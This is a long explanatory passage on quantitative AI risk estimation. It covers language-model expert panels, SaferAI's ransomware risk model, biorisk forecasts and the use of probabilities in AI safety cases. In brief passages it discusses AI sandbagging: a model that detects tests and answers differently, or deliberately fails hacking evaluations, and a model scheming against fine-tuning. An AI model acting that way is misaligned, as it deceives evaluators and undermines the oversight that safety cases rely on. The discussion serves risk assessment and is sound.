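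Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. A risk model's estimate of harm would therefore differ nearly twentyfold depending on whether the analyst used GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because both panels listed much the same limits on attackers.

The last study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Under high warming, both models' median estimates for 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. An organiser can therefore update a model panel cheaply, though the estimates may not have fallen by the right amount.

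### The ransom question

On one question in the ransomware study, the human experts and the model panels differed threefold because they interpreted the question differently. It asked about the average ransom. According to the worksheet, victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and those who pay give an average of $550,000. The human experts averaged only over victims who pay, so they started from $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five personas averaged over all successful attacks, so they started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

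The worksheet supports either reading, but if the risk model later multiplies the ransom by the chance of payment, using $165,000 counts that chance twice and lowers the expected loss to about $50,000.

The second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's estimates worse. Only one of its personas had read the question as intended, and it had answered $575,000. After the mediator noted in its summary that one expert was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its estimate to $275,000, reasoning that it was an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and said the others were probably including the chance of payment in theirs. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

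They found the source of the problem in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. Opus 4.1's published reasons didn't mention the 30% calculation. They also compared the models' answers with the human panel's. Without that comparison, four of the five personas starting from $165,000 would have looked like a consensus.

### The automated AI-risk outlook

Philip Tetlock is part of the AI forecasting project that Harford describes, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). It covers death tolls of a thousand or more and financial losses of a billion pounds or more. The table compares its figures for the largest death toll, a tenth of the world's population, with the median answers that human experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute for a similar event.

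| AI kills about a tenth of humanity by | AI forecasters | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 0.5% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | under 5% | 1% | 5% |

The AI forecasters also estimated an 8.5% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, so causes other than AI must account for at least 3.5 points of it. Their figures for AI are compatible with the experts' answers, but this is weak confirmation because the systems can read published surveys of experts, and "under 5%" could mean 4% or 0.4%.

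The outlook's forecasts of smaller losses can be scored against what happens. If AIRO gave a 20% chance each year of an AI-caused loss of a billion pounds, about two years in ten should have such a loss. If the forecasts were right, six or more such years would occur less than 1% of the time, so that many would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Scoring them would first require a rule for deciding when AI has caused a loss.

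Extrapolating from an event that kills a thousand people to one that kills a tenth of humanity requires an assumption about how fast the risk falls as the death toll rises. The gap between the two is nearly six tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase makes an event three times less likely, the largest loss is about 650 times less likely than the smallest. If each makes it five times less likely, the largest loss is about 13,000 times less likely. A small difference in the assumed trend therefore changes the final estimate about twentyfold, even if the same trend holds across the whole range.

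### How much a cheap panel is worth

Model panels are cheap and fast. Repeating the ransomware study cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes each time, whereas a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. An organiser can also ask a model the same question many more times than most human experts would tolerate. Each run starts with no memory of earlier answers, so she can test whether asking for odds instead of percentages changes the estimate.

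Model panels also leave a full written record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search the reasons from three AI forecasting companies alongside the forecasts of human experts. Readers can check the reasons for outdated facts or missing arguments, but the stated reasons can omit the most important step, as the ransom question shows.

Five personas provide little more information than one. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the varied personas in the malware study with five identical ones, the estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points. For example, if the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them would be about as informative as averaging 1.2 independent experts. Using models from different companies helps more, but they are trained on much of the same text.

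Many policy questions are conditional. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough for a company to decide what to do. For example, if companies add filters when attacks are rising, attacks may be more common after a company adds one, even though the filter works. The institute is studying such cause-and-effect questions with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

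Nobody has tested AI forecasts over many years, because competent systems are too new. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Earlier in 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten counts as a failure.

An AI system may be a bad judge of systems like itself. It could share their blind spots, and the developer that trained it has an interest in the answer. In the cyber studies, Opus 4.1 tended to give higher risk estimates than the human experts, so those results show no sign that it understated the danger. But the studies weren't designed to detect such a bias, and a model that can detect a test might answer seed questions honestly and the real question differently. A developer's own model could collect evidence and suggest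 doubts for a safety case, but people and other companies' models should supply the probabilities.

### What validation each use needs

| Use | Validation needed |
|---|---|
| Events due within months | A live record on similar questions that beats the base rate and any market price |
| Quantities in a risk model | Accurate estimates of similar quantities with known answers, from at least two companies' models, and a human panel for the quantities that most affect the result |
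| Updating a human panel's estimate | A match with the panel's original answer, then changes of about the right size in cases where the effect of new evidence is known |
| Effects of a policy | Accurate predictions of experiments whose results are still unpublished |
| Catastrophe decades away | A record on smaller losses, though this is only partial validation |

An organiser can also use quantities with known answers to correct the ranges. If a panel's ranges contain 30 of 50 true values, she can widen them all by the same factor until they contain 45, then widen the ranges for the real questions by that factor. The widened ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time if the real quantities resemble the test ones. They will probably still be too narrow for a system more capable than any in the test.

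## Building a quantitative model of an AI misuse risk

To work out how much harm to expect, a company has to combine an estimate from people or language models for one step of an attack with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much harm each successful attack does. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

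The method answers a weakness in how AI companies manage risk. Their safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do and attach precautions to each one. Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, object that a capability is only a source of risk. A company may know that its model can find software flaws without knowing how much damage will follow, so it can't tell whether its precautions are enough. The method has six steps:

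1. Choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Split the risk into factors that people can estimate separately.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Pick something measurable that indicates what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what value each factor would have at different levels of the indicator.
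6. Combine the answers by simulation.

### The ransomware case without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe all nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but asked human experts about only one, which concerns ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In this model, criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with language models.

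The model is a multiplication:

yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Nine of the steps can fail in this case, and the attackers must complete all nine. Each step's probability assumes that they have completed the previous one.

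The estimates of risk without AI came from government agencies, security companies and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The researchers estimated that 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year and that each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, mostly for recovery rather than ransom, these attacks would cause about $102 million in damage a year.

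They then compared this estimate with outside figures. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible. The ten groups contain 100 of an estimated 3,000 people in the business. If all 3,000 earned as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, and the research firm Chainalysis had counted $813 million for 2024. The rough agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm each factor, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total.

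### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

The researchers used two benchmarks to indicate what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five to serve as levels. For Cybench, they measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took.

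They matched each factor with the more relevant benchmark and asked experts what the factor's value would be if the criminals had an AI able to do every task up to a given level. Ten factors at five levels made 50 questions, each in the four-step format, which asks for a range as well as a best guess.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

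Some of the human answers seemed unreliable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because he had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

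### How the simulation works

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would lose the ranges and could badly understate the average damage. Suppose an expert considers three values for each of three factors, and finds all three equally likely:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $0.1m | $0.5m | $2m |

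The middle values multiply to $2.5 million. A simulation instead picks one value at random for each factor, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The table's values form 27 combinations, with results from $50,000 to $90 million. The median is $2 million, but the mean is $9.1 million because a few combinations are much worse than the rest. Four of the 27 exceed $20 million, so the expert's answers imply a 15% chance that yearly damage averages more than that.

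SaferAI's simulation works the same way, except that it draws from smooth curves fitted to each expert's range. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats. Morgan warned against averaging experts' estimates before a non-linear calculation, and this method avoids doing so. But with nine equally weighted experts, each supplies 11% of the results, so one very pessimistic expert could determine the 95th percentile alone.

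The simulated range shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much losses vary from year to year. If 5% of the results exceed $1 billion, that doesn't mean losses will pass $1 billion in one year out of twenty.

### What happened to attempts, success and damage

The table shows the ransomware results when the language model played the experts. The two right-hand columns give the most common simulated value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

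| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total yearly damage | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

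The criminals' estimated success rate is 6.4% without AI and 1.6% with it, but this doesn't show that AI makes them less successful, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 6.4% is the product of the best guesses for the separate steps. The 1.6% is the most common value in a skewed distribution of simulated outcomes, which can be far lower than such a product. Multiplying the most likely values of the nine steps gives crude but comparable rates of about 11% for the AI of late 2025 and 14% for the stronger AI. Doing the same for the whole formula gives roughly $260 million and $590 million a year, against $102 million without AI.

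The ranges are very wide. In the column for the AI of late 2025, the top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. That column is also out of date, because the AI it describes could solve only 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

The human experts' estimates of the damage AI would add were much higher than the language model's, in some cases over ten times as high. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. This is reason to suspect that the other eight models understate the damage AI would add.

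The AI of late 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to the language model's narrow ranges. Suppose a factor without AI is most likely 10 but could reach 100, and has a mean of 25. If the language model estimates that the factor with AI is most likely 12 and lies between 9 and 15, the best guess rises but the mean roughly halves. Anyone comparing risk with and without AI should therefore have the same panel estimate both, in the same format.

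The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. No single factor drove the increase across all nine models.

### A broad question about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute estimated the risk more directly in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached particular capabilities by early 2026.

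| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The forecasters' answers were similar. The safeguards were protection against users who try to trick models into giving forbidden answers, a ban on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. Together they removed almost nine-tenths of the added risk. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000).

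Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The surprise matters because the 0.3% depended on AI being unlikely to pass the test. An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes is consistent only if she thinks AI has at most a 20% chance of passing. A higher chance would put her overall figure above 0.3% even if there were no risk without a pass. Once AI has passed, she should estimate the risk at 1.5% to be consistent with her earlier answers, unless the early result persuades her that the test was a poor sign of danger. She should say which applies, and a director still using the 0.3% should ask her.

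### One broad question or many narrow ones

The biological study asked experts for the final risk directly, while SaferAI built it up from parts. In an online exchange with the researchers, a critic argued that the direct question would probably give a more accurate total. An expert who answers it can allow for anything she knows, including reactions that SaferAI's formula can't represent. For example, she may expect a profitable attack to attract more criminals, or firms to spend more on defence as their losses grow.

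The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which narrower questions produced better estimates, but conceded that the findings might not apply to AI. They also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show.

The critic was unimpressed that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every factor but would disagree about the total, they disagree about the formula. The organiser chose to multiply their answers, which hides that disagreement.

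Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other on AI risks. The researchers want to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the model, which seems the right plan. Suppose the factors multiply to $200 million, but the same experts estimate $1 billion when asked directly. The organiser can then ask what explains the fivefold difference, and may find that her model omits a route to harm.

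### Factors that rise together

The simulation treats each expert's factors as independent. If the factors in the three-factor example were instead all low, all in the middle or all high, with an equal chance of each, the estimates of the individual factors would stay the same. But the mean would rise from $9.1 million to about $31 million, and the chance of exceeding $20 million would rise from 15% to 33%.

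*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, says that assuming independence is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's questions partly address this problem, because every answer assumes a given level of AI and each step assumes that the previous one succeeded. But an expert who is unsure how useful AI will be to criminals will probably err in the same direction on every factor.

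Asking experts how the factors are related takes a lot of time. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and bad answers about the pairs could make the estimate worse than assuming the factors are independent. A quicker check is to run the simulation twice, first with the factors independent and then with them moving together. If the decision is the same both times, the organiser needn't ask about the pairs.

### Benchmarks as stand-ins for real attacks

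Some factors have little to do with either benchmark. SaferAI linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, but admitted that the connection is probably weak. It had no benchmark for deceiving people, although one of its risk models is about phishing.

A high score can also mislead. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are best at showing that a capability exists, and are much less informative about how often people will use it or with what result. Companies can tune a model to a popular benchmark, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Once a system solves every task, the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one.

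The experts therefore had to guess, without data, how a puzzle score translates into criminal success. Their estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. This may be because BountyBench's tasks are more realistic, or because the five chosen tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including records of real incidents and tests on simulated networks.

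### Missing scenarios and small panels

Nine scenarios can't cover all cybercrime. Workshop participants thought many current models in effect give a lower bound on the total risk, because they leave out many scenarios. A lower bound can still help a company choose between precautions, but it can't show that the risk is acceptable. If nine models add up to $800 million a year and the limit is $1 billion, the scenarios nobody modelled could easily push the total over the limit.

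The nine estimates may also be too high, because SaferAI assumes that criminals have full use of the AI and that their victims don't improve their defences. If only half the groups could get past an AI company's safeguards, the added damage in the ransomware model would fall by about half. The method also can't estimate the risk from entirely new kinds of attack. They have no history, so the no-AI figure is zero and there is nothing to multiply.

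Judging by the reef study, nine people are enough for a panel. The selection of this panel is more of a concern, because a fifth of those invited were willing to answer 50 difficult questions twice, and they may see AI differently from those who declined. The no-AI figures had even less scrutiny, since a single expert reviewed each model and saw the researchers' numbers before forming a view.

### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

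Krystal Jackson and several colleagues have proposed a different kind of model, which estimates the chance that AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a limit set in advance. Crossing it could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain conditions in which arrows show which ones affect which. SaferAI also uses one, but mainly to do the multiplication for a single attack. Jackson's covers the wider system and includes the victims' defences. (The workshop paper, which compares the two approaches, has authors from both teams.)

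Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that AI-enabled attacks cause over $1 billion of damage next year. The chance is 20% if AI can run such attacks and defenders respond slowly, 4% if AI can run them and defenders respond quickly, and 1% if AI can't run them. If there is a 50% chance that AI can run the attacks and a 50% chance that defenders respond quickly, the overall chance is 6.5%, which is above the limit. If a survey then shows that defenders are 90% likely to respond quickly, the overall chance falls to 3.3%. If a later test shows that AI can certainly run the attacks, it rises to 5.6%, which is above the limit again.

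These networks also have drawbacks. A condition that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024, but there is little data to estimate any of them. The arrows can't form a loop, so the standard version can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A 5% limit on risk gives a company a strong reason to argue that its risk is 4.9%, so someone outside the company should supply the inputs that matter most.

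### What practitioners still cannot settle

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several models. Two models may give very different totals and still rank the same precaution first, which is often all that a company needs to know. If the rankings differ, the organiser can look for the assumption that causes the difference. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do, but forecasters can weight each model by its track record, and AI risk models don't have one.

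The participants disagreed on how often to update a model. Most preferred to update it when something important changed, such as the arrival of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, rather than on a fixed schedule. The virology result was one such change. Updating this way requires a list of the model's assumptions and the evidence for each, so that someone notices when one fails.

Validation is the hardest problem. Nobody can compare a model of catastrophic attacks with past catastrophes, and even for ordinary cybercrime, reports of the damage vary widely between sources. An organiser can still test parts of a model. If experts say that AI raises novices' chance of completing one step from 20% to 40%, she can have 200 novices attempt that step on a practice network and give a random half of them the AI. If the experts are right, about 20 should succeed without it and 40 with it.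 Such a trial could show that the experts were badly wrong about the step, but she couldn't use it to estimate how many criminals will try.

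## Putting probabilities into an AI safety case

A risk model can estimate the harm an AI system might cause, but a board deciding whether to release the system also needs to know whether to believe the estimate. A safety case sets out the reasons for believing it. Its conclusion, or top-level claim, rests on narrower claims, and the lowest of these (the leaf claims) rest directly on evidence such as test results. Developers can state a probability within a claim, assign one to the argument, or meet a standard instead of giving a probability.

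### Where the number can go

A safety case might include a claim that states a probability, such as "The chance that criminals use this system to cause over $1 billion of damage next year is below 0.1%." The developer then has to defend the 0.1% figure, perhaps with a simulation like SaferAI's, and reviewers can dispute each input.

Argument confidence is the probability that an argument adequately supports its claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the reliability of a weather forecaster. If one in 20 of the days she calls sunny turns out cloudy, people can have 95% confidence in her next forecast of sun. That figure comes from her track record, but a developer writing its first safety case for a new kind of system has no such record, so its confidence is mostly a judgment.

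Developers can usually gain confidence by claiming less. A developer might be only 40% confident that its system gives criminals no help at all, but 90% confident that the yearly chance of $1 billion in damage is below 0.1%. According to Barrett and colleagues, putting the probability inside the claim also helps because it makes the developer reason about the particular system, whereas calculations of argument confidence apply the same general rules to every argument.

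Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C, which, according to Rushby (2017), sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software whose failure matters much less. Developers meet these objectives instead of measuring a tiny failure rate, and aviation's long safety record gives people reason to accept this. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most capable AI systems, so each developer must decide how much evidence is enough.

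### Logic first, numbers last

Barrett and colleagues used the Assurance 2.0 method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) designed it, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, to stop people from calculating the strength of a bad argument. A developer checks the logic, weighs the evidence and searches for doubts before assigning any numbers.

To pass the logic check, each claim must follow from the claims beneath it. This usually requires a side-claim stating what else must be true. Suppose a developer lists ten hazards and shows it has controlled each one. This establishes that the system is safe only if the list is complete, so completeness becomes a side-claim that needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the lower claims merely "strongly suggest" the higher one, because the gap may hide a safety flaw.

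When weighing evidence, the developer asks how much each result should change anyone's mind. One common measure is

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose reviewers are 80% sure that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, and it then fails a set of hacking tests. A harmless model would fail them 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, the reviewers should now be 98.8% sure. But if a dangerous model would recognise the tests and fail on purpose 90% of the time, they should be only 81.5% sure. In that case the tests add just 1.5 percentage points, so a developer's report of "over 80% confidence after testing" would mostly reflect what the reviewers believed before the tests.

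The developer then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. A defeater can be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. People who want their system approved are bad at finding defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues recommend asking coworkers who did not work on the safety case, and then outsiders, to look for flaws. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

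The search for doubts ends when the developer is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Small doubts can stay unresolved if their combined risk is acceptable. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of unresolved warnings from an automatic code checker, where ten might be tolerable but a hundred would not be.

This test is demanding for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly for systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, and they expect developers to understand almost completely how the system works, which nobody does for a large language model.

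### Seven days to take a system offline

In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that an AI system can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Developers can test for known kinds of attack but not for kinds that nobody has thought of, so the template relies partly on monitoring the world after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a small example with invented details. The developer claims that it would detect any new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This rests on three leaf claims:

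- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of learning that the top-level claim is false.

Each leaf claim has a side-claim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill, and the side-claim is that the drill resembles a real emergency. A known defeater is that managers under pressure may not follow the procedure when a shutdown would cost them money. A final side-claim is that the three steps follow one another without delay.

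The table shows the confidence that Barrett and colleagues assumed for each part and two ways of combining the figures.

| Part of the argument | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Revise the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Take the system offline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| No delay between steps | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
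| Whole argument | | | 0.17 | 0 |

The product rule comes from the usual formula for two claims both being true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true)

If A and B are independent, the last term is P(B), so the developer can multiply all seven figures to get 0.17, or about 0.2.

The lower bound comes from adding up doubts, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The argument fails only if at least one part fails. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

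confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which counts as 0. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the lower bound holds whether or not the claims are independent. Without assuming independence, we can infer only that confidence in the whole argument lies between 0 and 0.6, the lowest of the seven starting figures.

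To reach 95% confidence in the whole argument, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. Multiplying the confidences gives nearly the same requirement (the seventh root of 0.95, or 0.9927) as adding the doubts (1 − 0.05/7, or 0.9929). A full safety case is much larger, and with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. People can't reliably judge such small doubts, as Alpert and Raiffa's overconfident students showed.

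### A panel of 50 simulated experts

The leaf values in the example are made up, so Barrett and colleagues also tried a way to produce real ones. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The panel followed the Delphi method for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

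This panel estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Its estimates for seven of them ranged from 62% to 73%. These included the concerns that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities.

The seven higher figures, if right, seriously weaken the argument. Even if the defeaters overlap as much as possible, the chance that none of them holds is at most 27%. Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters before finishing its safety case, so the estimates apply to a template rather than to any real system.

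The figures are also hard to interpret. The claim "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no deadline and doesn't define "serious". If one hidden attack is enough to make the claim true, the probability is close to 100%. It could be far lower if most serious attacks must stay hidden, so an answer near 70% may reflect only how vague the question was.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 Metaculus questions that opened after December 2023, by which time the model's training data had ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra news. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, so its resolution may have been poor. The questions also had clear outcomes, unlike the defeaters.

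Repeating the whole exercise ten times changed the defeater estimates by only 4 to 7 points (one standard deviation). The method is therefore reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues wanted so that outsiders could check a developer's numbers, but the numbers may still be inaccurate because the same model can repeat the same mistake. The weighting also rewarded consistency rather than accuracy. Simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds counted most, so an expert who ignored a good argument could gain influence.

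### Why 17% is hard to interpret

If detection takes two days and revision takes three, one of the developer's leaf claims is false, but the developer can still take the system offline within its seven-day deadline. A result of 17% therefore doesn't mean an 83% chance of missing the deadline.

The claims also share causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the team has enough money, and that each of the three claims is 95% likely to hold if the money is sufficient and 35% likely if it isn't. Each claim is then 80% likely overall, and multiplying these probabilities gives a 51% chance that all three hold. The correct figure is 65%, because the claims tend to hold or fail together.

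Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product rule is exactly right for the cyber example, because each claim assumes that the previous step succeeded. For instance, the developer can revise the safety case "within five days of detection" only if it has detected something. They are right as long as whoever supplies the 0.9 for revision considers only cases in which detection succeeded, so the organiser should state that condition in the question.

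A more serious problem is that careful work lowers the score. Without the four side-claims, the product would have been 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. Including them cut the developer's stated confidence to 17% without making the system any less safe, so a developer that wants a high number can get one by writing a vaguer argument.

Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the result to allow for this, but gives no rule for how large the adjustment should be. Raising 17% to 95% would take a factor of about 5.5, and a developer under pressure to release could probably find reasons for an adjustment that large. Reviewers should ask for the figures before and after any adjustment.

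In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use and instead choose the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion. The table applies some of their rules to three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 0.55 |
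| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | average of the three | 0.85 |
| Each is an independent reason for the same conclusion | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

With the same three starting figures, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. Choosing among rules is better than using one for everything, but the choice now affects the result more than the experts' estimates do. The developer should have to justify that choice before anyone calculates the result.

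### Independent lines of argument

The last row of the table shows the appeal of a multi-legged argument, which supports one conclusion in several separate ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's two-legged example, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

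They then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence that the legs are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls to about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. That can't be right if independence is the only thing in doubt, because adding a second supporting leg shouldn't lower the total. If the legs aren't independent, the engineers still have the 95% from testing, so a better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

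Shared causes make a multi-legged argument weaker than it looks. Suppose the cyber developer has two monitoring systems, one watching criminals' chat groups and one collecting alerts from other companies, and each has an 80% chance of catching a new attack. If they are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the same team runs both, with the same chance of being short of money as before, both miss it about 11% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities was too pessimistic in the earlier case, where the shared budget affected claims that all had to hold, but it is too optimistic here, where only one system has to work.

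In *The Use of Multi-Legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another based on mathematical proof. In a fairly plausible case, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. But they also found cases in which a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered overall confidence. This could happen, for example, if a very long run of passed tests made people suspect that the test couldn't detect failures.

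Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network, which lets analysts include shared causes like the team's budget but can need many probabilities, as the previous section described. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no one can derive a network automatically from a safety case, because it doesn't record how the claims depend on one another. They say the numbers in their example were "plucked from the air". Even so, the network drew their attention to the method for deciding whether each test result was correct, which the original argument had assumed to be reliable.

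### From confidence to a failure rate

A board that hears "we are 99% confident that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts" may plan for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To be safe, it should plan for a much higher one. Let *x* be the doubt (0.01) and *y* the claimed limit (0.001). If the claim is true, the failure rate is at most *y*. If the claim is false, the worst possibility is that the safeguard always fails. The chance of failure on the next attempt is therefore at most

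(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

which comes to about 0.011, or 11 times the claimed limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To support an overall figure of 0.001 in this way, the developer would need something like 99.95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000.

The bound is very cautious, because few safeguards fail every time. If tests have already shown that a failure rate above 5% is very unlikely, the board could replace the 1 in the formula with 0.05, which lowers the result to about 0.0015. Cheap tests that rule out terrible performance can therefore lower the overall figure more than expensive work to prove that performance is excellent.

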